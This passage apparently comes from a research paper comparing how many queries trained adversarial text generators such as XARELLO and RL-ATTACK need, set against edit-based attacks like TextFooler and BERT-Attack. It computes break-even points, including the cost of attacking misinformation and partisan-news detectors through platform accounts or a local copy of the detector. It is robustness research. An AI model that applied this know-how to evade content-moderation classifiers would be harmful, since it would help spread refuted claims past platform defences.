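| Compared with | Rotten Tomatoes, queries saved per text | Texts to repay 1 epoch | 100 epochs | Financial PhraseBank, queries saved per text | Texts to repay 1 epoch | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4 | 40,800 | 4.1 million | 24 | 3,130 | 626,000 |
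| Genetic search | 464 | 352 | 35,200 | 812 | 93 | 18,500 |
| Strongest edit search | 928 | 176 | 17,600 | 1,283 | 59 | 11,700 |

The genetic search gives the fairest break-even point on Rotten Tomatoes, because its success rate of 86.9 percent is close to the generator's 85.5. If training stopped after ten epochs, the attacker would need to attack about 3,500 texts to break even. Choosing the best of three seeds, as Roth and colleagues did, would triple that number. Running the strongest edit search on all 359 of their test sentences would take about 350,000 queries, only slightly more than two epochs of training.

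The generator saves only 4 queries per text compared with TextFooler, but it succeeds more often. If the attacker stopped at the first success and averaged about 9 queries, the saving would grow to 43 per text and the break-even point would fall to about 3,800 texts per epoch.

Setting the baseline with fewer candidates would help more. About 87 percent of the training queries go to the 48 candidates that set each training sentence's baseline. With 4 candidates instead, an epoch would need about 32,500 queries, a fifth as many. The baseline would be noisier, though, and the training was already unstable.

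Each training run took between 4 and 64 hours on one GPU. The paper gives no time per text for the edit-based attacks. If a search took one minute per text and the generator's time were negligible, a training run would start to save time after 240 to 3,840 texts. All 24 runs on one dataset would have taken between 96 and 1,536 GPU hours, although an attacker who already knew the best settings could skip most of them.

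Przybyła and colleagues report 18 to 42 hours of training for XARELLO on a more powerful GPU. Adaptation on the claims task takes between 360,000 and 1.8 million queries, including those for the 400 texts used to check its progress. XARELLO saves 199 queries per refuted claim compared with BERT-Attack, so the savings offset the training queries after roughly 1,800 to 9,000 claims. On partisan news, BERT-Attack succeeds twice as often with slightly more queries, so XARELLO would not be the better choice for any number of articles.

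Whether training queries should count depends on where the attacker sends them. On a platform that accepts about 50 posts a day from one account, XARELLO's 8 queries take a morning and BERT-Attack's 207 take more than four days. But training XARELLO through that account would take at least 20 years and possibly almost 100, so in practice an attacker would need many accounts or a local copy of the detector.

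Chen and colleagues assume that such a copy is available and leave training out of their query counts. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs. If training used each pair once, with one query per rewrite, RL-ATTACK would need about 110,000 attacks to save as many queries over the untrained version as it used in training, and about 11,700 to save as many over TextFooler. Those training queries are easy to run on the attacker's own machine. But an attacker with a local copy also has its gradients, and could run HotFlip or GBDA on it without any training.

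These break-even points assume that the target stays the same. The generator that Xu and colleagues trained against an LSTM seldom fooled BERT, so an attacker who faces a new classifier may have to train again. An edit-based attack runs a new search for each text, so it needs no retraining when the target changes. Developers who want to test each new version of a classifier on a few hundred sentences would therefore usually need fewer queries with an edit-based attack.
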